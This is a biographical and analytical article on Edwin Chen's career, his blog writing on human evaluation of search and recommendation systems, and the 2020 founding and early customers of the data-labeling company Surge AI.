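# Edwin Chen's early career and the founding of Surge AI

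## Education and jobs before 2020

Edwin Chen is the founder and chief executive of Surge AI, a company that sells human judgments to AI developers. He started it in 2020, after studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and working for a hedge fund and several large technology companies. Surge's customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to a September 2026 profile by Contrary Research, which publishes reports on private companies.

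Surge has sold these customers collections of text and images that people have sorted into categories. It has also sold comparisons, in which a person reads two chatbot answers to the same question, picks the better one and explains the choice, and scoring sheets that specialists such as doctors and lawyers write for tasks in their own fields. More recently, Surge has built simulated settings in which an AI system practices a job and earns rewards for doing it well.

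Companies like Google and OpenAI hire outside firms to grade their models' output, work that The Information called critical but unglamorous. They do this because training a model requires a standard for good answers, and for much of what people ask a chatbot, that standard is the judgment of knowledgeable people. A model can learn fluent English from raw text, but not which of two fluent answers a doctor would trust.

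### Data labeling and human evaluation

Data labeling means having people attach judgments or categories to examples so that developers can use them to train or test a model. In the simplest kind, a person marks whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Forbes' *The AI Billionaire You've Never Heard Of* (2025) used that example to describe the older, badly paid form of the work, which Surge says it has left behind. Surge's workers try to write questions that a model will answer badly, judge its replies and write out what a perfect reply would contain. People in the business call such workers raters, judges, labelers or annotators, more or less interchangeably.

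Human evaluation measures a system by asking raters how good its outputs are. In *Moving Beyond CTR*, Chen (2014) explained it using Amazon's book recommendations. Amazon shows a row of related titles on each book's page, and Chen asked a rater who had just enjoyed Robin Hobb's fantasy novel *Fool's Assassin* to judge the first three. The rater called two good but not great, partly because each was a later volume in a series the rater had not begun. The rater found the other only okay and was put off by its cover.

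An engineer can learn from even this one set of answers that the system is offering sequels to people who have not read the first book. The usual measure, click-through rate (the share of an item's appearances that lead to a click), would not have revealed this. Shoppers can't tell from the row of covers that a book is a sequel, so they would click on it just as often.

Averaging the answers of a few hundred raters gives a score for the whole system. Chen noted that a company with hundreds of thousands of such judgments could use them as labeled data to train a model to predict relevance. Evaluation and data labeling differ more in how the company uses the ratings than in what the rater does.

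Someone who searches for Barack Obama's date of birth should find it at the top of the results page without clicking anything, so a click there is a sign of failure. According to a post by Surge AI, this is why Google and Bing ask trained raters to judge how relevant the results are.

### The biographies on Chen's blog

The best evidence for Chen's earlier career is a line or two he wrote about himself in the footer of his blog. The blog prints its current footer under every post, so the footer may be newer than the post above it. *Improving Twitter Search with Real-Time Human Computation*, by Chen and Jain, discusses searches from the 2012 American presidential campaign, but one surviving copy has a footer from October 2014 at the earliest, because the list of recent posts beside it includes *Moving Beyond CTR*, which Chen published on October 7, 2014.

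The same method puts four copies of the footer in order. The third accompanies Chen's *Surge*, the post in which he announced the company in 2020, and the fourth accompanies a later essay, Chen's *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*

| Copy of the footer | Studies at MIT | Employers, in Chen's order |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 or after | Math, computer science, linguistics | Microsoft Research, Clarium, Twitter, Google |
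| Later, but before the Surge announcement | Math, linguistics | Microsoft Research, Clarium, Twitter, Google |
| Surge announcement, 2020 | Pure math and linguistics research | Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox |
| Essay on Facebook, after 2020 | Pure math, theoretical computer science, linguistics | Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox, Microsoft Research |

In the two older versions, Chen gave a field for each employer: speech recognition at Microsoft Research, quantitative trading at Clarium, advertising at Twitter, and machine learning at Google. The order looks chronological, and the dates that can be checked fit it. The two newer versions, written when Chen had customers to win, look more like a sales biography. In them he called himself a former "lead" at all of the companies together, left out Clarium, and added Dropbox and Facebook. These later lists are probably not chronological,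 since they put Google first and Microsoft Research last.

The word "lead" may also be inaccurate in at least one case, because The Org, a website of company organization charts and staff profiles, lists Chen as a research intern at Microsoft.

### Choate and MIT

According to Contrary Research, Chen grew up in Crystal River, Florida, a town of about 3,400 people, took calculus in eighth grade, and went on a full scholarship to Choate, a boarding school in Connecticut. The sources agree that he studied mathematics, computer science and linguistics at MIT, except for the footers in which Chen left out computer science. He seems to have done some research there as well. The Org lists a position at MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory, and in the 2020 footer Chen wrote of "research" in mathematics and linguistics.

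It is less clear whether Chen earned a degree. Contrary Research reports that he left in his third year to work at Clarium and never returned to school. MIT News, the university's news service, calls him "Edwin Chen '08" in two notices, one of them about a Forbes article. The Org lists him at MIT until 2010 but specifies no degree. The headline of Nguyen (2025), *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire*, calls him a graduate, but in the article Nguyen wrote only that he "studied" at MIT.

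These accounts conflict less than they appear to. American universities commonly identify former students by the class they entered with, so "'08" does not establish that Chen graduated in 2008 or at all. A headline is poor evidence when its article makes a weaker claim. Chen claimed no degree in any of the four footers. The biographies that accompany his public appearances don't claim one either. The AI conference RAISE Summit used the word "studied" in 2026, as did Lenny's Newsletter's podcast interview *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon*. People who hold MIT degrees tend to mention them, and Contrary Research is the only one of these sources with a definite account of how Chen's studies ended. He most likely left without a degree, but MIT or Chen would have to confirm this.

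The year Chen left is harder to determine. His third year would normally have been 2006–07 if he was in the class of 2008, or 2008–09 if he was in the class of 2010. Nguyen gave his age as 37 in September 2025, so he would have been about 16 on entering with the class of 2008 and about 18 with the class of 2010. Sixteen is young, but not implausible for a boy who was doing calculus in eighth grade. MIT is probably a more reliable source for its own class years than a profile website, so the earlier date is somewhat better supported.

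### Microsoft Research and Clarium

Chen interned at Microsoft Research, where he worked on speech recognition. No source gives a date for the internship. If he went straight from MIT to Clarium, it must have taken place during his studies, perhaps in a summer, which would fit its place in the older footers.

Clarium Capital was a hedge fund owned by the investor Peter Thiel. Chen described his job there as quantitative trading, using statistical models to decide what to buy and sell, and The Org also associates him with algorithmic trading. His blog archive includes an introduction to pairs trading, a strategy that bets on two related prices moving back together after they drift apart. The newer footers don't mention Clarium, and Chen's public biographies tend to omit it too, which makes it look as if he went directly from university to technology companies.

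### Twitter and Google

Chen was at Twitter in the autumn of 2012. He and Alpa Jain wrote in the present tense about the company's work, including a system that sent suddenly popular searches to human judges. One of their examples was a spike in searches for "Big Bird" on October 3. They thanked the Revenue team, which is consistent with the footer's "ads at Twitter." The dates he started and left the job are uncertain.

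Google was probably Chen's next employer. He had left by August 15, 2014, when he wrote "when I was at Google" in a post titled *Propensity Modeling, Causal Inference, and Discovering Drivers of Growth* (Chen, 2014). If the older footers are in chronological order, he worked there for less than two years, sometime between October 2012 and August 2014.

At least part of the work concerned YouTube, which Google owns. Chen studied how people's viewing changes when they discover a channel they love, and he surveyed users about why they were watching more or less than before. The Org lists his title as core science manager. In the Surge announcement, Chen wrote that he had built the human evaluation platforms at YouTube and Twitter.

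It is unclear what he did just after leaving Google. In October 2014 he mentioned a crowdsourcing platform that he had "built on my own" and referred to "my own human workers." He named no employer, and he harshly criticized the book recommendations in Google's online store, which may suggest that he had already left the company.

### Dropbox, Facebook and the last job before Surge

Chen most likely worked at Dropbox and Facebook between 2014 and 2020. He listed neither company in the two older footers but listed both in the newer ones. This is only suggestive, since people forget to update their biographies, and the second older footer may well have been out of date while it was still online. Forbes reported in 2025 that he had left the San Francisco Bay Area seven years earlier, in about 2018, but the move may not have coincided with a change of job, since all the large technology companies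 have offices elsewhere.

The Org lists Chen as director of data science at Dropbox, the file-storage company. Little else is available about his work there, making Dropbox the least documented of his employers.

Nguyen, drawing on The Information, wrote that Chen built search and recommendation algorithms at Facebook and helped find the data to train them, and that slow and inaccurate labels particularly frustrated him in this work. In a later essay on Facebook, Chen recalled that when the company tuned its systems for engagement, the restaurant chain Hooters came up first in a search for places to eat in Houston.

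Sources give different titles for his jobs at these companies. Lenny's Newsletter describes him as a research scientist at Google, Facebook and Twitter. Nguyen called him a machine-learning engineer, and the start-up jobs site Wellfound lists him as a former "engineering and research lead." He could have held all of these titles at different times. Only The Org matches specific titles to specific companies, and its title for Facebook, "AI specialist," is vague.

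Sources also disagree about which company he left to start Surge. Contrary Research reports that he left Twitter in 2020. The Org lists his employers before Surge, most recent first, as Facebook, Dropbox, Google and Twitter, and Nguyen gives the same order. The evidence for Facebook is better. Chen listed Twitter before Google in the older footers and had left Google by August 2014, so he could have left Twitter in 2020 only if he had returned there after Google.

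Chen may have returned to Twitter for a second period, which a list of his employers would not show. Andrew Mauboussin, who joined Surge as its first engineer in August 2020, had led anti-spam work at Twitter, and Contrary Research emphasizes the background he and Chen shared there. Chen's return would explain how they met, but so would many other things. Contrary Research may also have mixed up the two men's careers.

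Chen's last employer before Surge and the month he left are both uncertain. The Org dates his time at Surge from January 2020, but Chen wrote in his announcement that the company came about when COVID had put many educated people out of work or kept them at home, which in the United States suggests March or later.

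## Technical writing and human evaluation work

Chen's blog documents his ideas better than his jobs. His list of its posts in early 2022 had 35 titles, 27 of them from July 2012 or earlier. Most of these early posts explain a topic in mathematics or statistics, or look for patterns in a public data set. The few posts that anticipate Surge came later, except for one on Mechanical Turk that is missing from the list. In these few posts, Chen repeatedly argued that a company should ask people what they think of its product rather than infer it from their clicks.

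### Teaching and data posts

The oldest title on the list concerns Amazon's recommendation system, and recommendations remained a favorite subject. In March 2011 Chen began posting notes on the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films. In *Netflix Prize Summary*, Chen (2011) called them a rough draft from papers he had read "way back when." In a fuller summary that followed, he showed how to break a rating into parts. If Alice gives *Inception* four stars, the rating starts from an average of 3.1, loses 0.5 because Alice is a harsh critic, and gains 0.7 because most people like the film. That makes 3.3, and the remaining 0.7 reflects Alice's own taste for the film.

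On August 22, 2011, Chen posted *Introduction to Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, which explains latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method for finding topics in unsorted documents. Saarland University's catalogue of teaching materials lists the post as a basic introduction. It starts with five short sentences about food and small animals. If a user asks for two topics, LDA might put the breakfast sentences in one and the kitten sentences in the other, and split a sentence about a hamster eating broccoli 60–40 between them.

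The method rests on a deliberately crude story about writing. The writer picks a mixture of topics for the document, then for each word picks a topic from the mixture and a word from that topic. LDA works backward from the finished documents:

1. Choose the number of topics, and assign every word in every document to one of them at random.
2. Take one word, and assume that the assignments of all the other words are correct.
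3. For each topic, find the share of the document's words that belong to it. Then find the share of that topic's words, across all documents, that are this particular word. Multiply the two.
4. Draw a new topic for the word at random, with probabilities proportional to these products.
5. Do the same for every other word, and keep going around until the assignments settle down.

Say the word is "broccoli," and three quarters of the document's words are currently assigned to a food topic and one quarter to an animal topic. If "broccoli" makes up 10% of the food topic and 1% of the animal topic, multiplying the two shares for each topic gives 0.075 for food and 0.0025 for animals, so the word is 30 times as likely to be assigned to food.

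LDA produces lists of words, which a person then has to name. When Chen ran it on the emails of Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, one list began with game, fish, moose and wildlife, and he had to read it to decide what it was about.

*Exploring LSTMs* similarly treated long short-term memory networks, which are neural networks that retain information as they process a sequence. Chen admitted in the post that his eyes had glazed over when he first learned about them. The post appeared sometime between October 2014 and the launch of Surge.

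In 2012, Facebook ran a contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, to predict missing links in a social network. In *Edge Prediction in a Social Graph*, dated July 31, Chen (2012) reported winning one of the prizes. To find candidates for each user, he simulated a random walk from person to person that repeatedly jumped back to that user. He then scored each candidate with a model that used about 30 facts about the pair. One of the most useful was whether the candidate already followed the user.

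Earlier that month he had mapped what people call soft drinks. For *Soda vs. Pop with Twitter*, Chen (2012) collected tweets with a location that contained phrases such as "drink soda." He grouped nearby tweets and colored each group by the word that stood out most against the average. "Soda" stood out in the Northeast and far West, "pop" in most of the Midwest, and "coke" in the South, which roughly matched an existing survey.

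FlowingData, a site about data visualization, described the world map as the new part. It showed "coke" across almost all of Europe. Chen conceded that the European result was probably an error. He had tried to filter out tweets about the Coca-Cola brand, but his filter often couldn't distinguish the brand from the drink, which a person reading the tweets would have done better.

### Human judges in Twitter's search

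Twitter had a similar problem with words whose meaning changed suddenly. In October 2012, people searched for "Big Bird" because Mitt Romney had mentioned the *Sesame Street* character in a presidential debate. Software that relied only on the old meaning would have shown them ads for children's television, and the searches would be over within hours.

Chen and Jain described Twitter's solution on the company's engineering blog on January 8, 2013. It worked like this:

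1. Twitter logged each search, and a program built on Storm, a system for processing data as it arrives, kept a running count for each query.
2. The program checked whether a query had become popular. It considered how recent the searches were, where they came from, and when raters had last looked at the query.
3. It posted a popular query as a task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept checking for a reply.
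4. A rater answered questions about the query, such as which category it belonged to, whether it meant a person, and whether there were likely to be interesting pictures of it.
5. Twitter's software passed the answer to the search and advertising models, which used it the next time someone made the same search.

Once a rater had filed "Big Bird" under politics, a searcher would see ads from Barack Obama or Mitt Romney instead of ads for *Dora the Explorer*. The program often sent queries back to be rated again. "Clint Eastwood," for example, normally means films, but during the 2012 Republican convention it probably meant politics. Engineers call this human computation, meaning that the software uses a person's judgment as one of its steps, much as it would use a database.

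Choosing the raters was the less obvious part of the design. Chen and Jain had tried in-house staff, who did good work but kept regular hours, and Twitter found it hard to hire more of them. They had also tried open crowdsourcing, either with Amazon's standard filters or through CrowdFlower, a company that supplied such workers. This brought in plenty of people, but spammers got through. A company can catch spammers by planting questions with known answers or by using statistics to identify good workers, but both methods take time and money, and neither suits tasks that require free-form answers. Turnover also made the workers hard to train.

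Twitter kept a small pool of hand-picked raters from Mechanical Turk. They lived in different places and worked at all hours, so the engineers could ask for thousands of judgments before lunch and have them by the time they got back. The raters used forums and chat rooms to ask the engineers questions and discuss hard cases with each other. The raters also suggested categories that the engineers had left out.

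Trusting these raters also saved time. The usual safeguard against bad answers is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer, which means waiting for more than one response. Suppose raters from the open market are right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of three would be right about 78% of the time. A single rater who is right 90% of the time is more accurate, and the system can use the answer as soon as it arrives. Chen and Jain gave no accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether Twitter's raters were that accurate. Relying on one answer also means that no other rater can catch an honest mistake.

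Chen had worked out much of this earlier, in *Making the Most of Mechanical Turk*, a post from the first half of 2012. He advised running a first task with Amazon's filters on, finding the workers who did it best, and using only them from then on. He had thrown out entire tasks because workers spent less than five seconds on each item and clicked at random. He also found that asking people to explain their answers made the good ones easy to recognize.

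His best workers expected about $8 to $14 an hour. Chen thought their judgments were as good as those of in-house judges he had paid $20 to $30, and sometimes better, although he published no measurements. He suggested that newcomers start at about $6 to $8, the low end of which was below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Workers worried more about rejection than about pay rates, because a customer on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work and refuse to pay for it. Chen therefore recommended promising in the instructions not to reject any honest effort.

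Twitter declined to tell the news site Talking Points Memo, for its article *Inside Twitter's Human Search Army* (2013), how many raters it had, how it evaluated them or what it paid. One rater, who went by "workasaurusrex," replied to the site. He taught special education full time and did this work on the side. He had once posted on a forum about spending a weekend on a couple of thousand tasks without knowing if he would be paid, but he told the site that experienced workers seldom had this problem and that he enjoyed the work.

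VentureBeat's *Twitter will now use humans, not just machines* (2013) presented the system as new, but a Twitter spokesperson told Talking Points Memo that the company had used human computation for some time, for instance to measure how well its search worked. Neither the spokesperson nor the two engineers gave a figure for any improvement in search or advertising, so the engineers' post is good evidence that Twitter built the system, but not that it improved either one. The post also doesn't show which parts of the design came from Chen, from Jain or from the teams they thanked.

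Chen later edited the post. He and Jain had originally written that their judges came from "the best of Mechanical Turk," a phrase Talking Points Memo quoted. A copy from October 2014 or later has "the best of the crowdsourcing world" instead, and several other mentions of Mechanical Turk are gone. Chen had his own crowdsourcing platform by then, which may be why he made the changes.

### The case against click-through rate

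At Twitter, raters supplied information that the product needed. In *Moving Beyond CTR*, an October 2014 post, Chen used raters to judge a product's quality. He asked readers to imagine Amazon replacing all its book suggestions with pornography. The click-through rate would soar, but nobody would think the suggestions had improved.

Revenue has the same weakness. If Amazon filled the row with shinier, more expensive items, sales might rise for a while and then fall as customers decided that the shop was too expensive. An eBay shopper who clicks a lot may be failing to find the right item. Chen concluded that a company that wants relevant suggestions should measure relevance directly, and that this requires people, because if computers could already measure relevance, engineers would have no problem left to solve.

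The pornography example proves that clicks and quality can diverge. Chen offered no data on how often this happens with the changes that engineers actually consider, few of which are so extreme. He called human scores "useful complements" to clicks and revenue, and suggested that companies show two versions to raters before trying a new one on the public. Raters can compare them in a couple of hours, while a live test may take weeks.

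He then tried the method on three online bookstores. A couple of hundred raters each chose a book they had enjoyed in the past year and looked it up on Amazon. They rated the first three suggestions by other authors and explained their ratings. The four possible ratings were "great" (the rater would definitely buy the book), "decent," "not great," and "terrible" (the rater definitely wouldn't buy it).

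For Amazon's first suggestion, 47% of raters said they would definitely buy the book, and another 29% said they might. Its next two suggestions did somewhat worse, at around 65% positive. Across all three, raters gave positive marks to 68% of Amazon's suggestions and 58% of Barnes & Noble's. They marked 51% of the suggestions in Google's Play store as terrible.

Chen also had workers sort the bad suggestions by what was wrong with them. One rater, who had read Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* as a guide to getting on in life, didn't want *On War*, a treatise on actual warfare. Others saw children's books suggested alongside books for adults. Google's mistakes were more basic. Workers found that 45% of its bad suggestions were unrelated to the original book and 14% were in another language. In another 32% of cases there was no suggestion. Chen guessed that the store had few books to offer, which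 would mean that Google's score partly reflects its stock rather than its algorithm.

Chen published no error bars. A rough calculation, assuming 200 raters for each store, gives Amazon's ten-point lead over Barnes & Noble a margin of error of about five points if all the ratings are independent, and a little over nine if each person's three ratings count as only one. Amazon was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Google's result is too poor to be explained by sampling error.

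Adding more raters would not fix the study's other weaknesses. People tend to pick popular books, as Chen acknowledged, and a store probably has more data for making suggestions based on those. Its scores for obscure titles could be much lower. The raters also didn't buy anything, and what people say they would buy is an imperfect guide to what they do buy. A scale that asks about buying is also an odd choice for a study of relevance. One rater rejected a book because they disliked its author, which reflects the rater's taste and doesn't necessarily mean that Amazon suggested an unrelated book.

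### Chen's own crowdsourcing platform

The raters in the bookstore study came from a platform Chen had built himself, about six years before he founded Surge. He didn't name the platform, though elsewhere in the post he mentioned "a crowdsourcing platform like Hybrid," which may or may not have been his. He ended by inviting readers who used or wanted to use crowdsourcing to write to him about what they were doing, apparently to gauge demand.

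He used the platform again for a study of the home-rental site Airbnb, published by November 2015. In *Product Insights for Airbnb*, Chen (2015) asked 100 raters to think of a trip they wanted to take, search for a place to stay and rate the results. They judged about two thirds of the results good. Results lower on the page got lower ratings, as they should if Airbnb's ranking works, which is some reassurance that the raters weren't answering at random. Chen warned that the raters might not resemble Airbnb's real customers.

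The explanations were again more useful than the scores. One rater wanted a romantic ski weekend in Wisconsin, added "skiing" to the search and got a room near a city. Chen found that Airbnb had matched the word to the description of the host, who liked to ski. In the accompanying slides, *A Human Touch*, Chen called click logs "sparse and difficult to interpret" for a business like Airbnb. People book only a few trips a year, and a log can't show whether someone skipped a listing because it was too expensive or because it was irrelevant.

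The platform's size and fate are unknown, as is whether it had paying customers. Chen probably ran it alongside other work for at least part of this time, since a footer from October 2014 or later adds "data science at Dropbox" after his job at Google.

### The 2022 essay on Facebook

On February 12, 2022, Chen applied the argument to social media in an essay published by Surge AI. By then he headed the company, which sold raters' judgments. He also posted an introduction to the essay on his own blog. The essay reuses the 2014 post's example of a search for Obama's date of birth.

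In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by what it called meaningful social interactions, which Chen described as essentially comments, likes and shares among friends and family. If a woman leaves an angry comment on an infuriating video her uncle shared, and he insults her in return, the ranking system learns from this activity to show her more of the same. Chen wrote that the Facebook experiments with the largest gains on this measure also regularly gave the biggest boost to low-quality content, but he cited no particular experiment.

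Chen proposed that Facebook measure its stated goal by asking people directly. Raters would see the top posts chosen by two versions of the ranking system and score, from 1 to 5, how much closer each post made them feel to friends and family. Facebook would launch the version with the higher average score. It could also train its models to predict these scores, and set a goal such as raising the average by 15% in a quarter.

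As a demonstration, 100 Surge raters judged their own Facebook feeds. On a scale from −2 for a horrible post to +2 for an amazing one, Facebook scored 0.47, about halfway between a post the rater would ignore and a "pretty good" one. That score is hard to interpret without one for another site or another version of Facebook's ranking. The raters' comments are more informative. One rater was happy to see a friend with breast cancer looking strong, and another wanted to drop a friend who kept posting against vaccines.

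Chen preferred paid raters to surveys of ordinary users. He argued that few users answer surveys and that those who do are unusual. On systems he had worked on, engineers deliberately made recommendations worse and survey satisfaction rose. Paid raters can also learn long guidelines, which makes their answers more consistent, even if they don't fully match the public. His argument is persuasive for search, where a trained stranger can judge whether a page answers a question. It is weaker for personal feeds, because training can't teach a stranger to judge whether a photograph brings someone closer to a sister. The raters had to judge their own feeds, so it matters a good deal whether their friends and families resemble everyone else's.

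In his introduction, Chen wrote that he had seen the same problem at all three of his former social media employers. At YouTube, optimizing for watch time had led to needlessly long videos. At Twitter, optimizing for favorites and replies had put toxic posts at the top of the feed. He called human evaluation an approach he had "often worked on," but gave no internal figures and didn't say whether any of the three companies had chosen a ranking system because raters preferred it. The 2013 post confirms that Twitter used raters while he was there. He wrote his account of Facebook after he had started selling human evaluation services.

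## Why Chen founded Surge AI in 2020

When Chen announced Surge in 2020, he said he had started it because large companies couldn't get good labels and the pandemic had left many educated people free to make them. By 2025 he was also presenting the company as a response to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, and as a way to shape advanced AI. These later reasons are compatible with the earlier ones but do not appear in the announcement.

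### The November 2020 announcement

Chen announced Surge AI on his blog on November 30, 2020, writing that he had started the company earlier that year. He recalled that at Google, Facebook and Twitter, backlogged in-house labelers took months to supply the data his teams needed. Their work was also often poor, because managers couldn't easily monitor it from an Excel spreadsheet. Outside labeling companies were even slower and worse. His teams would wait three months for 10,000 rows of labeled text, then find that half the labels were spam.

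At 30 seconds a row, one person could label 10,000 rows in about two working weeks, so most of the three months was probably spent waiting. The spam would also have been hard to identify and remove. If the spammers clicked at random between two categories, half of their answers would be right by chance, leaving a quarter of all the labels wrong.

Chen named neither the labeling company nor the year, and nobody else has confirmed the story. It is still believable because he was complaining about random clicking on Mechanical Turk in 2012, before he had a labeling company to promote. He later told Diebold (2022), in *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*, that engineers who wanted to use Google's labeling tools had to write custom code, have an internal team review it and wait for the next software release. Even a small project could take months to start.

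Chen wrote that the remedy was the human evaluation platforms he built at YouTube and Twitter. Twitter's 2013 account of its search system supports what he wrote about Twitter, but Chen is the only source for the YouTube platform. An engineer who changes companies can no longer use a platform built inside the old one. That is a fair argument for selling such a platform as a separate business, although Chen didn't make that argument himself.

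Chen argued that judging hate speech or misinformation takes skilled, motivated people, and the COVID pandemic had made many of them available for such work. One may have been Maria, who has a doctorate in biochemistry and whom Surge AI later quoted as glad to earn money from home during the pandemic. Surge chose whom to quote, so she may not be typical of its workers.

### The first product and customers

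Chen pitched Surge as "MTurk 2.0," a version of Amazon's marketplace with stricter quality control, faster results and a selected workforce. Customers could hire Surge's raters or use its software with their own raters. They could also connect their programs to Surge and collect human judgments in real time, much as Twitter's search system had done.

Surge offered a broad service. It labeled text and images in more than a dozen languages, moderated content, and helped customers check whether their AI was fair. Its workers also made phone calls to gather business and medical information, a task closer to clerical outsourcing than to AI research.

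All the early figures come from the company. Chen claimed that Surge had grown tenfold in six months, was labeling millions of images and pieces of text a week, and had cut customers' waits to a few days from three to six months. Tenfold growth in six months is fast but not hard for a company that starts with one or two small customers, and Chen gave no starting figure. He also wrote that relabeling old data had improved customers' models by 50%, but did not say what he had measured.

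Surge AI's *Case Studies* describes two customers of the kind the announcement targeted. One was a large, unnamed social media company that wanted better filters for hate speech, misinformation and spam. The other was Neeva, an ad-free search engine founded by former Google employees, which used Surge's raters to measure the quality of its results. The case studies are undated, but both jobs closely resemble Chen's earlier work.

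Surge AI's *Stellar Data* quotes an engineering director at a large social media company whose story is much like Chen's. The director's team took six months to gather data, and half of it was unusable. Surge then replaced a year's worth of data in two weeks. Retraining on the new data reportedly raised the models' AUC by 63%. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen harmful post above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A 63% rise is possible only from a starting score of about 0.61 or lower, so either the old models were barely better than guessing or the director calculated the gain another way.

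### The first colleagues

Andrew Mauboussin, Surge's first engineer, had studied computer science at Harvard. Besides his work at Twitter, he had applied machine learning to financial modeling at Kensho Technologies, according to Contrary Research. He has run Surge's engineering since joining in August 2020.

Bradley Webb became Surge's third employee in 2021 and is now chief operating officer, according to Sylvain's profile *Bradley Webb*, from Dartmouth's business school. Webb worked at Facebook until 2019, then spent two years at AppFolio, which makes software for property managers. If he was the third employee, Surge had at most two employees when Chen announced it, so contractors must have done nearly all of the labeling.

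Several of these early colleagues had worked on keeping spam and abuse off large websites, experience that suited a company that sold labels for content moderation. Surge AI's *Creators of Thought*, a staff page, lists Webb as a former leader of Facebook's "Integrity and Data Operations" teams. Jefferson Lee, who leads Surge's language-model products, was an early engineer on a similar team at Airbnb, though the page doesn't say when he joined Surge.

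Chen appears to be Surge's only founder, since no source names a second one. 20VC, a podcast about venture capital, titled its 2025 episode page *Surge CEO & Co-Founder, Edwin Chen*, but the text on that page calls him the founder, as does Surge's staff page. Chen may have added slightly to the confusion, because he began the announcement with "I started Surge" and later wrote that "we" had created it.

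Sources also differ on the founding year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives 2021 for both the founding and the launch in its profile *Surge AI*. Chen's announcement rules this out because it shows that Surge already had customers in November 2020.

### The first work for AI labs

The announcement doesn't mention any AI labs. Contrary Research dates Surge's work for OpenAI to 2021 and its work for Anthropic to 2022, and the labs' papers are consistent with both dates.

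In October 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems that test whether a language model can reason through several steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports that OpenAI hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems, then used Surge to collect more. OpenAI may have started working with Surge a few months earlier, since Surge lists among its projects OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset*, published on June 10, 2021.

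Most of Surge's earlier work had involved sorting things that already existed. For GSM8K, its workers had to invent problems and write out the solutions. Surge AI described the process:

1. Surge looked for workers with degrees in mathematics or science. Another qualified worker reviewed each newcomer's first five problems before the newcomer could join the team.
2. The workers wrote problems that took two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. OpenAI supplied machine-written problems for inspiration, but these often made no sense, so most workers started from scratch.
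3. Software compared every pair of problems and flagged those that were too alike. Surge threw out a problem about the prices of soda and water because it matched one about pens and pencils.
4. Two workers solved each problem again, and Surge checked any case where an answer differed from the original. This caught ambiguous wording as well as bad arithmetic. In one problem, Nathan adds blankets to his bed, and a reader can't tell whether there was already a blanket on it.

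OpenAI repaired or discarded the problems on which workers disagreed, then tested a smaller sample and found that workers still disagreed on 1.7% of them. This figure is better evidence of quality than Surge's testimonials because it comes from the customer. But it measures disagreement after the repairs, and a math problem is much easier to check than a judgment about hate speech.

Anthropic became a customer later, probably in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company's April paper on training a chatbot with people's preferences, describes workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk. In November, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) credited Surge with supplying its participants, at a minimum of $20 an hour. The start date is uncertain because research often takes place months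 before a paper appears. According to Surge AI, Anthropic had found it laborious to recruit and check its own workers, and chose Surge after hearing about its work for other labs. If so, the OpenAI projects helped Surge win its next big customer.

The November paper also gives an outsider's view of Surge's workers. Ten people took part, five on each of two tests. In each group, one person working without AI help did far better than the rest, scoring 84% against 57% on one test and 89% against 49% on the other. The researchers excluded both from the results because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model. They couldn't completely rule out cheating, but based on their other dealings with the pair, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

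### What Chen added in later interviews

By Chen's account, summarized in a July newsletter from 20VC (2025), he knew what he wanted to build, made the first version in a couple of weeks instead of waiting to raise money and hire engineers, and found "already a giant demand." The newsletter writer henrythe9th reported that Chen built it in his apartment in a month. The difference matters little, since "first version" is vague and Chen had built a crowdsourcing platform by himself years before.

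According to Product Tapas, a newsletter that summarized the same interview, Chen then posted about the product on his blog and immediately found customers. But the blog makes this seem unlikely. The November announcement already claimed six months of growth, and the post listed before it is the one on LSTMs. Surge must have found its first customers some other way, perhaps through Chen's former colleagues.

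Chen described a broader motive in December on Lenny's Podcast (2025). He said he had repeatedly failed to get the data he needed at Google, Facebook and Twitter. After GPT-3 came out, he realized that models able to write code, tell jokes or cure cancer would need a new source of data. He recalled starting Surge a month later with the single mission of pushing the frontier of AI. He again cited bad labels, as in the 2020 account, but did not mention the pandemic.

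The timing is possible but tight. Frank Chen and Sonal Chokshi (2020), in *16 Minutes on the News #37*, date the GPT-3 paper to late May 2020. A month later would be late June, only five months before Edwin Chen announced six months of growth. He may have been rounding, either in 2020 or in 2025. The dates fit less well if he was counting from GPT-3's release to outside developers, which came after the paper.

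People in the industry were already excited about GPT-3 in July, but Chen's November post didn't mention it or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. This doesn't prove that he had no such ambitions, because the post advertised to engineers who needed labels, and describing a larger goal such as curing cancer would not have helped them judge how soon they would get those labels.

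Other parts of Chen's later account conflict more directly with the record. On the podcast, he complained that data companies had focused on "really simple things like image labeling" and said he had "always hated" the term data labeling. In 2020 he had titled his announcement "Surge: Data Labeling You Can Trust," offered image recognition as a service, and boasted of the number of images Surge labeled.

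Chen was still comfortable with the term "data labeling" in September 2022. When Diebold asked him what it was, he gave the example of tweets containing hate speech. He mentioned checking whether language models were honest and safe as just one of several uses, along with sorting customer reviews and support tickets. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, and the demand that followed probably contributed to the new emphasis.

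Chen also told Forbes that he started Surge partly because of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life," in which a linguist learns to communicate with aliens. He studied linguistics at MIT, so his interest in language predates Surge, but there is no way to check what part it played in his decision.

The reasons Chen gave in 2020 explain his decision best because they were specific, he gave them within months of acting on them, and they match what Surge sold and whom it hired. They don't fully explain why he waited so long when he had been complaining about labels for a decade. Chen gave a plausible reason on Lenny's Podcast, where he said he had never wanted to start a company because he expected to spend his days in meetings and looking at financials.

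### Surge's check of Google's labels

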